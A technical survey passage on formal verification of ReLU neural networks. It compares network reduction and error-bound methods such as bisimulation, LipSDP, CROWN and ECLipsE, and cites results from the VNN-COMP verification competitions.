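The first test network has one input in [−10, 10] and one hidden layer of ten units with random weights. Drummond and colleagues replaced it with networks of one to nine units. The proven bound, which they describe as conservative, held every time and fell steadily as they added units. The largest error they observed did not follow this pattern at two units. A smaller bound therefore doesn't always mean a better network, and they recommend comparing several sizes.

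The procedure for choosing the smaller network's size adds units until the proven bound, the error on sample inputs, or both fall below a tolerance. The sampled error may be an acceptable criterion for a device that only needs a good approximation, but verification must rely on the proven bound.

The second test network has four layers of four units, and its reduced-order replacement has three layers of three. For comparison, Drummond and colleagues also pruned the original by setting the 32 smallest of its 56 weights to zero. The pruned network gave a constant output of ½, while the reduced-order network reproduced some of the original's variation. Engineers normally retrain a network after pruning it, but Drummond and colleagues didn't, and they note that retraining might have restored its performance. Restricting the multipliers to diagonal matrices made the program faster but changed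 the network it produced.

### The program contains the network it replaces

Drummond and colleagues tested only what they call academic examples, because semidefinite solvers scale poorly. Even with a faster solver, bounding the difference between the two networks would take a larger matrix than bounding the original network directly. The matrix in the constraint has a row for every input, every unit of f and every unit of g. If a ten-unit network replaced the 500-unit digit classifier, the matrix would have 784 + 500 + 10 + 1 = 1,295 rows, before adding rows for the outputs, compared with 1,285 for bounding the classifier directly.

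The synthesis program is therefore larger than a direct proof with the same kind of relations. Solving it might still be worthwhile if many later proofs could use the same g, but for networks with hundreds of units, solving it even once is the computation the reduction was supposed to avoid. The program's size matters less for the original purpose of fitting a network onto a small device, because the device never runs the program.

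### Running both networks side by side

A less ambitious approach takes g as given and computes only ε. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, do this by joining f and g into one network:

1. Both networks receive the same input.
2. Their layers run in parallel, with no connections between them.
3. If g has fewer layers, the extra layers pass its values on unchanged.
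4. A final layer subtracts the output of g from the output of f.

The joint network computes f(x) − g(x), so ε is the largest size of its output over the input set. A reachability tool can bound ε by computing a set that contains every possible output. The resulting ε is exact if the tool computes this set exactly, and too large but still valid if the tool overestimates it.

How much too large depends heavily on the tool. In the four-unit example, the linear parts of f and g cancel, and the difference that remains is 2r − h3 − h4, where r = ReLU(u1 − 0.5) is the unit in g. Since r and h3 are the same function, this equals h3 − h4, but a tool that handles each unit separately doesn't use that fact:

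| Method for bounding the difference | ε | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Comparing matching units | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With interval arithmetic, the result is no better than applying it to f directly. The last row compares h3 and h4 each with r, using the differences in their weights and biases, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

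*SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, automates this kind of comparison. It derives linear bounds on the activations of both networks and on the accumulated error. At each layer, it updates the error using the difference between the two weight matrices. This suits a compressed network that keeps the original's layout, since the matrices then have matching entries. But the certificate is probabilistic, and a robustness proof needs an error bound that is guaranteed for every input.

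### How large the error can be

Xiang and Shao call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the set. The term comes from computer science, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match the other's behaviour at every step.

They first tried a random network with five layers of 50 units and one output. They trained a network with two layers of ten units on its input-output data and computed a bound of ε = 26.1227 on the difference between the two networks' outputs. All the outputs they plotted differed by no more than this, as the bound guarantees. But a proof on the small network needs a margin of more than 26, so training a small network to fit the data doesn't by itself produce a useful replacement.

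The aircraft collision-avoidance networks gave much smaller errors. Xiang and Shao replaced 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden units, by networks with 20, then checked one safety property after enlarging the set of unsafe outputs by ε. The times here are totals over the networks in each row:

| Outcome | Networks | Range of ε | Time on the originals | Time on the replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
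| Proven safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7.2 s |
| Uncertain, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4.2 s |
| Uncertain, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 1.7 s |

The proof succeeded for every safe network with an error ε of up to 0.0254 and failed for every one with an error of 0.0369 or more.

The uncertain cases need a second run on the original network. The six safe networks that failed are also among the slowest to verify, so these reruns take most of the time that the replacement was meant to save. Verifying all 27 originals takes about 2,238 seconds, while trying the replacements first and then rerunning the nine uncertain cases takes about 1,805 seconds, or 19% less.

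Even that figure leaves out the time to compute ε, which Xiang and Shao don't report. The joint network contains all 300 original units plus 20 more, so bounding its output is at least about as hard as bounding the original's. If each ε was used to verify only this one property, the method may have saved no time.

### A cruise controller

A single error bound is more useful for a controller, because a controller runs the same network repeatedly. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) studies adaptive cruise control, in which a network sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The network has five inputs, including the car's speed and the distance to the other car, and five layers of 20 ReLU units. Its replacement has two layers of five units.

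In the test, the car ahead brakes, and the verifier has to show that the distance stays safe for three seconds. The network chooses a new acceleration every 0.01 seconds, so the verifier bounds its output 300 times. At each step, the verifier computes the possible outputs of the small network, enlarges that set to allow for the difference between the two networks, and works out where the two cars could be at the next step. Xiang and Shao computed the largest difference, ρ = 1.0234, once in advance.

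The whole calculation took 1.099 seconds with the replacement and 12.355 seconds with the original controller, about eleven times as long. Xiang and Shao don't say that the shorter time includes computing ρ.

They also enlarge the set by too little. They add a ball of radius ρ/2 around the small network's outputs, but ρ is defined as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs, so the radius has to be ρ. For example, if the small network g always outputs 0 and the original network f always outputs 1, then ρ = 1, and a ball of radius ½ around 0 doesn't contain 1. Their algorithm also never checks that the controller's inputs stay in the set for which they computed ρ. Ladner and Althoff avoided that problem in their quadrotor test by returning to the original controller whenever the states left the permitted set.

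Correcting the radius would widen the computed sets but should hardly affect the running time. The conclusion about safety would probably still hold. The cars start 83 to 86 metres apart, while the required distance at their starting speed is about 52 metres. If we ignore friction and the controller's reactions, a constant error of 1.0234 in the commanded acceleration would shift the car's position by about 3.3 metres in three seconds. In a scenario with a smaller safety margin, using half the correct radius could make an unsafe system appear proven safe.

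### Bisimulation from the weights

Computing ε from the weights alone would avoid running a reachability tool on the original network. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) starts with the case where the error is zero. The method divides each layer into groups of units. Two units may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total weight from each group in the previous layer.

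In Prabhakar's example, two first-layer units form a group. One second-layer unit receives weights 1 and 3 from them, and another receives 2 and 2. Both pairs of weights add up to 4, so if the first-layer units always have the same value v, both second-layer units receive 4v from the group. One unit with an incoming weight of 4 can therefore replace the second-layer pair. Applying this argument layer by layer shows that the reduced network gives the same output as the original for every input.

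A polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest network of this kind. It first groups the units in each layer that have the same bias and activation function, then splits any group whose members receive different totals, until no such group remains. The result doesn't depend on an input set, unlike that of removing stable units. But trained networks seldom contain exactly equal biases and totals. In the four-unit network, all four biases differ, so the algorithm removes nothing.

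Prabhakar therefore relaxes the conditions to a δ-bisimulation, in which the biases and totals within a group may differ by up to δ. The merged unit takes its values from the members of the group, so several reduced networks may be possible. There may also be no single best grouping. If δ = 0.2 and three units have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, one can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three.

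In the four-unit network, h3 has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.5, and h4 has weights (1, 0.1) and bias −0.55, so they can share a group when δ = 0.1. Simplifying the stable units h1 and h2 and giving the merged unit the weights and bias of h3 produces the one-ReLU model g from above.

### Why the error bound grows with depth

Suppose that, in one layer, each merged unit's value is within ε of the values of all the units it replaces. Prabhakar shows that in the next layer the difference is at most

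```
a·ε + b

a = (units in the layer) × (largest absolute weight leaving it)
b = δ × (groups in the layer × largest value in the layer + 1)
```

The term a·ε is the existing error, scaled as if every unit had the largest weight and none of the errors cancelled. The term b is the new error from unequal totals and biases.

In the four-unit network, the inputs have no error, so the error after the hidden layer is at most b = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1) = 0.3. At the output, a is 4 and b is 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1) = 1.0, because there are three groups and h1 can reach 3. The bound is 4 × 0.3 + 1.0 = 2.2, but the true difference never exceeds 0.05. Subtracting 2.2 from the minimum of g gives a lower bound of −1.2, which is too low to be useful.

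For a network with k layers, Prabhakar's proof uses the largest a and b of any layer and doubles the error before each new layer, which leads to

```
ε  ≤  b·((2a)^k − 1) / (2a − 1)
```

The (2/a)^k in the printed theorem must be a misprint for (2a)^k, since it would make the bound negative whenever a is above 2. With a = 10 (for example, 50 units and a largest weight of 0.2), the correct formula gives a bound of about 3.4 million times b after six layers.

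The proof also bounds the hidden values by a Lipschitz constant times the size of the input. This bound fails for networks with biases, because their units can have nonzero values even when the input is zero. Proven ranges for the reduced network's units would be a safe substitute. Prabhakar reports no experiments, and the growth with depth suggests the formula is unlikely to give useful bounds for deep networks unless δ is extremely small. The groups may still be useful, because another method can measure the error of the resulting network.

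### Certified first-order models

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute ε without giving the original network to a complete solver. The method is mainly meant for neural networks that replace the equations of a physical system, but it also applies to those that replace a larger neural network.

They divide the input set into boxes. In each box, they replace f with a linear function plus an interval that contains everything the linear function leaves out. If f is a smooth formula, the linear function comes from its value and slope at the centre of the box, and a standard error bound from calculus gives the interval. The complete verifier Marabou then searches the box for an input where g could be ε or more away from some value the linear model allows. There are three possible results:

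- If Marabou finds no such input, g is within ε of f throughout the box.
- If it finds one and the true difference there exceeds ε, the input is a genuine counterexample.
- If it finds one but the true difference is at most ε, the linear model was too coarse, and the method cuts the box in two.

The method also cuts a box without calling Marabou if the interval is wider than ε. To choose a direction, it moves a short distance from the centre along each input in turn and picks the input for which the linear model's error is largest. Processors can work on different boxes at the same time.

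Linear models made verification much faster on larger networks. The earlier method used dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear formulas directly. On networks with three layers of 64 units, dReal finished two of nine test systems within an hour, while the new method finished all nine in between 3 and 193 seconds. dReal was faster on some smaller networks, because the new method takes time to prepare the problem for Marabou.

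To test compression, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. They then trained a network with five layers of 128 units to imitate it. Because a ReLU network has kinks, the error bound from calculus doesn't apply to it, so they used CROWN to compute linear upper and lower bounds on the large network in each box. Marabou therefore had to analyse only the 640 units of the small network. The linear bounds, which take much less time to compute, represented the 5,120 units of the large one.

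This largely avoids the circularity in Drummond and colleagues' synthesis program, but it requires a very large number of boxes. Although the network has only three inputs, certifying an error of 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop computer and required processing 3,504,327 boxes. Mathiesen and colleagues name the number of inputs as the main remaining limit, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with it.

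Another of their experiments shows why sampling can't replace certification. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a simple two-equation system, and its mean squared error on test data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The method still found 1,955 counterexamples to a tolerance of 0.1. It certified 97.2% of the input domain in 64 minutes, so a later proof could rely on the network as long as the network's inputs stayed in the certified boxes. The tolerance can also vary from box to box, so a proof can subtract a smaller error where the two functions agree closely.

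### When one error bound is worth computing

If computing ε takes C seconds and each query takes T seconds on f and t seconds on g, the replacement saves time overall after C/(T − t) queries. The cruise-control replacement saved about 11 seconds for each three-second scenario, so if, for example, computing ρ took a minute, six scenarios would make up for it. The Lorenz compression took 89 hours, so it saves time overall only if there are a great many queries or the queries are very slow on the large network.

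These numbers apply only if the proofs still succeed with the extra error, and reuse can make that harder. A larger input set covers more queries, but enlarging the set can increase ε and never reduces it. Enlarging the box of the four-unit network to [0, 2] × [0, 2] triples ε, from 0.05 to 0.15. On the original box, the lower bound on f is then 0.85 instead of 0.95, which is still ample. On the whole enlarged box, the property holds because the true minimum of f is 0.05, but g falls to 0, so the lower bound is −0.15 and the proof fails. The replacement can therefore settle many easy queries, but f is still needed for those with little margin.

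In a control loop, the error enters at every step and affects the state from which the next step starts. The usual approach is to treat the error as a disturbance. Mathiesen and colleagues write the next state as g(x) + d, where d can be any vector whose entries are at most ε in absolute value. Every path of the original system is also a possible path of this disturbed system, so a safety proof for all disturbances covers the original. But the proof has to allow for the worst disturbance at every step, even if the real errors would mostly cancel, so a long simulation needs a smaller ε than a single query.

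Controllers suit this approach because they often have few inputs and run the same network thousands of times. For an image classifier with 784 input pixels, halving each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes, so this method cannot bound the error over all possible images. It could instead compute ε for a small ball around each image, but every new image would then need another calculation involving the original network, and a verifier might as well try to prove the property on that network directly.

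## How reduction compares with methods that keep every unit

A verifier can keep every unit if each one takes very little computation. The fastest verifiers replace each ReLU with a straight line, which turns the network into a linear function of its inputs, and then process many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Other researchers have tried to solve the semidefinite programs with less computation.

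### One backward pass

CROWN and its successors compute a lower bound on an output by working from the output back to the input:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's unit outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with a linear function of its pre-activation z. If its weight is negative, use the chord above the ReLU graph. If its weight is positive, use a line below the graph, α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Stable units are already linear.
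3. Substitute the formula for z, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its interval gives the lower value.

For an upper bound, the chord and the line swap roles.

On the four-unit network, a single pass gives f ≥ 1 + 0.95u2 ≥ 1.0, the same bound as the triangle relaxation, without solving a linear program. Each of the five bounds in the branch-and-bound tree for the two-unit network s also takes one pass.

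The choice of α can matter a great deal. Take the earlier example d = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), whose true maximum over [−1, 2] is 1. The chord for the first unit is 2(u + 1)/3 and the line for the second is α(u − 1), so

```
d ≤ 2(u + 1)/3 − α(u − 1)
```

The largest value of the right-hand side is 2 if α is 0 or 1, but only 4/3 if α = 2/3. α-CROWN looks for good values of α by gradient descent. The bound of 4/3 is slightly better than the 1.37 from the semidefinite program that treats the units separately, but worse than the bound of exactly 1 from the coupled relation.

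### Adding the splits

Splitting on whether the first unit is active closes the remaining gap. If it is active, its output is u, and α = 1 gives d ≤ u − (u − 1) = 1. If it is inactive, α = 0 gives d ≤ 0. Two passes therefore prove the exact bound without relating the units to each other.

Splitting the second unit first is less effective. When it is inactive, the pass gives d ≤ 2(u + 1)/3. This bound reaches 2 at u = 2, but the unit is active there. The verifier can exclude such inputs by adding β(1 − u) with β ≥ 0, which is never negative when the unit is inactive. With β = 2/3, the bound becomes 4/3. The active case also gives 4/3, so this split does not improve the bound.

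Recomputing the ranges after the split helps. In the inactive case, u is at most 1, so the first unit's chord becomes (u + 1)/2 and the bound falls to 1. In the active case, the first unit is always active and d is exactly 1. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, named after these two kinds of variable, added a step that tightens ranges this way.

For one output, a pass takes about as many multiplications as the network has weights. Finding ranges for every hidden unit takes more, roughly half a billion multiplications for seven layers of 250 units and 784 inputs, but a GPU can do that in a fraction of a second. Splitting produces cases with the same layer sizes, so the GPU can process large batches of them together.

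### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on the same queries, using cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, scored 1,430.2, and PyRAT, which mainly uses zonotopes, scored 1,228.4. CORA, the Munich toolbox developed by Ladner, Althoff and colleagues, came fourth with 987.2.

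These are the shares of queries that α,β-CROWN and CORA solved on four sets of fully connected ReLU networks:

| Networks | ReLU units | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 90.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | up to 700 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Image classifiers | 1,750 | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85.0% | 79.4% |

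The last row makes the verifiers look better at proving robustness than they are. α,β-CROWN solved 153 queries on the 1,750-unit classifiers, 131 by finding a counterexample and 22 by proving the property. It left 27 unsolved, so it proved fewer than half of the properties it didn't refute.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came close behind with 2,278.6.

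CORA came sixth with 1,055.5 points. Much of the gap between it and α,β-CROWN is because CORA has results on 13 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN has results on 24. CORA averaged more than 80 points on those 13.

CORA's rank is weak evidence about network reduction. The team describes its entry as using zonotopes, splitting and a procedure that narrows down the unsafe inputs, but doesn't mention reducing the network. None of the other 12 descriptions mentions it either. The competition therefore shows how well verifiers perform without reduction, but not how much reduction would help.

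SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, helps to show what splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither proves the property. Here are its results next to those of two full verifiers:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | 1,750 units: proofs | 1,750 units: counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
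| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 25 | 127 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 21 | 119 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 21 | 126 |

The full verifiers found more than twice as many proofs as SuperSimple on ACAS Xu, but α,β-CROWN found only four more than SuperSimple on the large image classifiers. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so cutting the input box soon fixes many units as active or inactive. The image classifiers have at least 784 inputs, and the time limit averages 30 seconds per query, so there is probably too little time for splitting to help much.

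Some queries are also hard to settle for networks trained to be easy to verify. One benchmark has 60 robustness queries on convolutional classifiers with certified training, chosen to include cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 38 of the 60.

### What a competition "proof" guarantees

α,β-CROWN is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the verifiers in the competition are large programs, and they make mistakes. The 2026 tables list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for another verifier called nnenum, and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA.

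Some entries also include methods that don't guarantee correct answers. In 2025, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 photograph queries, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 queries must have received both answers. NNV includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Rounding causes further disagreements. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers therefore ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment and required its input to lie exactly within the permitted set. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the decision reproducible but that it still depends on rounding. An exact reduced model doesn't avoid these problems, because a verifier still produces the proof on that model.

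### Splitting the semidefinite matrix

LipSDP's matrix constraint has a row for every input and every hidden unit, but most of its entries are zero because it links only adjacent layers. A matrix with this pattern, an example of chordal sparsity, is positive semidefinite if and only if it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each cover two adjacent layers. Replacing the large constraint with several small ones therefore leaves the bound unchanged.

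For a classifier with 784 inputs and seven layers of 250 units, the full matrix has 2,534 rows. The largest piece has 1,034 rows, and each of the other six has 500. The arithmetic needed to factorise a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, so factorising all seven pieces takes about a ninth as much arithmetic as factorising the full matrix.

The solver also has to compute how to divide the entries where two pieces overlap. In this example the overlaps add about 188,000 unknowns, so the total saving depends on the solver. Overlaps are much smaller in deep networks with narrow layers, which gain the most from this technique.

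Splitting the matrix of the semidefinite program does not help when a network has one hidden layer, because its inputs and hidden units already form a single piece. The 500-unit digit classifier of Ebihara and colleagues has one hidden layer, so splitting would not have shrunk its program, but removing its stable units did.

### Lipschitz bounds one layer at a time

A solver can also avoid the large matrix altogether by eliminating one layer after another. Let T_k be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer k, and define

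```
M_0 = I
M_k = T_k − ¼·T_k·W_k·(M_(k−1))⁻¹·W_kᵀ·T_k
L²  = largest eigenvalue of W_(K+1)·(M_K)⁻¹·W_(K+1)ᵀ
```

Each M_k must be positive definite, meaning vᵀM_k v > 0 for every nonzero vector v. The formula for M_k comes from minimising LipSDP's quadratic expression over the changes in the previous layer. The matrix M_K then limits how far the last hidden layer's outputs can move for a given change in the input, and the final line turns this limit into a bound on L.

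A solver that chooses all the multipliers together obtains LipSDP's bound. ECLipsE, a 2024 method, chooses them layer by layer. This takes much less computation because no matrix is larger than a single layer requires, and the total work grows linearly with depth. But multipliers that suit one layer may not suit later ones.

The four-unit network shows how much this can matter. Suppose that we give all the hidden units the same multiplier and choose it by a formula that uses only the first weight matrix, making the smallest eigenvalue of M_1 as large as possible. The result is L ≤ 2.83. If the choice also takes the output weights into account, the bound is LipSDP's:

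| Choice of multipliers | L | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (product of layer norms) | 4.00 | −0.83 |
| Formula, first layer only | 2.83 | −0.002 |
| Including the output weights | 2.00 | 0.58 |

ECLipsE has a fast version based on a formula and a more accurate version that solves a small semidefinite program at each layer, taking the next layer's weights into account. The formula gives a much tighter bound than the product rule, but not quite tight enough for a proof.

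### Local slopes do the work of removing units

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, a successor from 2026, also uses information about the input set. LipSDP assumes that each unit's slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the slope stays between a and b over the input set, a stronger relation holds:

```
(Δy − a·Δz)·(b·Δz − Δy) ≥ 0
```

For an always-active unit, a and b are both 1, so the relation becomes −(Δy − Δz)² ≥ 0, which forces Δy = Δz. For an always-inactive unit, both are 0, so the relation forces Δy = 0. These are the same substitutions that remove stable units from a network.

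LipSDP with local slopes therefore gives the same bound as LipSDP on the exact reduced model. For the four-unit network, both lower the bound on L from 2.00 to about 1.416, which proves f ≥ 0.998. Removing the units also shrinks the matrix, while local slopes leave it at its original size. A verifier can use both methods, but combining them doesn't tighten the bound further.

### Storing a large matrix as a thin one

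These Lipschitz methods leave out the products that relate pairs of units. Ebihara and colleagues include them to get tighter bounds, which leads to a doubly non-negative relaxation. This relaxation allows the matrix of all these products to be any positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries, whatever its rank.

The unknown matrix for the 500-unit digit classifier has 1,285 rows and 826,255 distinct entries. A low-rank factorisation represents the matrix as VVᵀ, where V also has 1,285 rows but only a few columns. With ten columns, V has 12,850 entries, and VVᵀ is positive semidefinite whatever their values.

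The saving is limited because the solver must still handle about 500,000 inequality constraints that the products impose on a 500-unit layer. The factorised problem also isn't convex, so the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution.

A suboptimal solution can make the result unsound. The relaxation maximises the output change, so stopping the solver early may give a number below the true maximum. A valid bound also needs multipliers. Suppose the matrix M built from these multipliers isn't quite positive semidefinite, and its smallest eigenvalue is −δ. If |v|² ≤ R² for every vector v the network can produce, then vᵀMv ≥ −δR². Adding δR² to the bound on the expression being maximised therefore makes the bound valid, and loosens it only slightly if δ is tiny.

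The reduced digit classifier wouldn't need a factorisation, because with rotated pixel coordinates its matrix would have 63 rows and only 2,016 distinct entries, which a standard solver can handle.

### Guarantee, tightness, size and reuse

| Method | Guarantee | Source of slack | A large test | Reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | Complete, given enough time | Treats units separately until it splits them | 286,820 units | New search for each input |
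| LipSDP | Sound bound on L | Covers all possible biases | 256 units | One L serves all inputs |
| Semidefinite program coupled in blocks | Sound bound | Omits some relations between units | 300 units | New program for each input set |
| Removing stable units | Equals the original | None added | 286,820 units | Same input set and its subsets |
| Merging units to overestimate | Output never below the original's | Takes the largest or smallest weights | 600 units | All non-negative inputs |
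| Replacing units with ranges | Contains the original's outputs | Loses dependence on the inputs | 62,464 units | Same input set and its subsets |
| Separate small network | Within ε of the original | ε | 5,120 units, 3 inputs | Wherever ε holds |

The network with 286,820 units appears twice because Zhong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on both the original and the reduced version. Reduction made the proofs 2.5 times as fast, but α,β-CROWN could also verify the original network.

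Few methods are easier to reuse than a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for every input set. However, it gives a looser bound because it has to cover the network's steepest slope anywhere. Using local slopes tightens the bound, but the constant is then valid for only one input set.

### Passing a reduced network to these solvers

A verifier can use the exact reduced model in place of the original, but the form of the model affects the result. The always-active units that REDNet adds keep their ReLUs, so LipSDP again allows for them switching off. On the four-unit network, this returns the bound to about 2.00, whereas the model with a bypass around the hidden layer gives 1.416. Anyone who combines REDNet with LipSDP should therefore also fix the slopes of the added units at 1.

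In a deep network, bypasses cause a different problem. They link layers that aren't adjacent, which destroys the pattern that lets a solver split the matrix or work layer by layer. REDNet's fixed-slope form avoids both problems.

Networks with interval biases work with any verifier that accepts an extra input for each interval. A Lipschitz certificate has to start from the margin at the centre under the worst bias instead of the original margin. Any sound verifier can handle the proof for merged networks that overestimate the original output, but the refinement loop of Elboher and colleagues also needs counterexamples, which a method that only computes bounds doesn't provide.

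One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, does the opposite of exact reduction. It rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the output stays the same, which makes the property harder to verify. For example, the always-active unit h1, with pre-activation z, can be replaced by 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which uses two units that can switch. Networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, and removing only the stable units wouldn't undo this change.

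### What the evidence can't settle

Few experiments compare reduction directly with a current verifier. Elboher and colleagues tested merging against Marabou in 2019, while the competition's leading tools run on GPUs. The image tests also use radii that aren't comparable, even when the numbers are similar, because Ebihara and colleagues used a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 and most of the other tests let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount.

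Comparisons of tightness can also mislead. The coupled semidefinite program of Khalife and colleagues gave much narrower output ranges than α-CROWN, but it took far longer, and α-CROWN ran without splitting. A branch-and-bound search given the same time might have closed much of the gap.

### Whether faster solvers have overtaken reduction

Methods that keep every unit have a strong case for yes-or-no robustness queries. In 2019, even with merging, Marabou left more than a third of the ACAS Xu properties unsolved after 20 hours each. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 queries of the ACAS Xu benchmark within about two minutes each. The two sets of properties may differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. GPUs don't fully explain it either, since nnenum, one of the three, ran without one.

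The case for reduction is that it helps compute bounds that relate units to one another. The best example is the 500-unit digit classifier. Reduction made its semidefinite program solvable, and solving it gave the exact worst-case change in the output, which a robustness proof doesn't provide.

However, that reduction worked so well because only 26 units were unstable, and a network with few unstable units also suits branch and bound. The search would consider at most 2^26 (about 67 million) activation patterns, and pruning would probably eliminate nearly all of them. Proving the nine margins needed to verify the class might take far less than the 38 minutes that the semidefinite program took.

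Reduction followed by a coupled semidefinite program is more likely to be worthwhile when there are too many unstable units for a search to finish but few enough for the program to fit in memory. With 100 unstable units, there are up to 2^100 activation patterns, while the solver's system of equations takes about 3.3 gigabytes by the earlier estimate. With 200 unstable units, the system takes about 52 gigabytes. The most informative test would therefore run both methods on the same images with the same time limit, at radii that leave between 50 and 200 units unstable.
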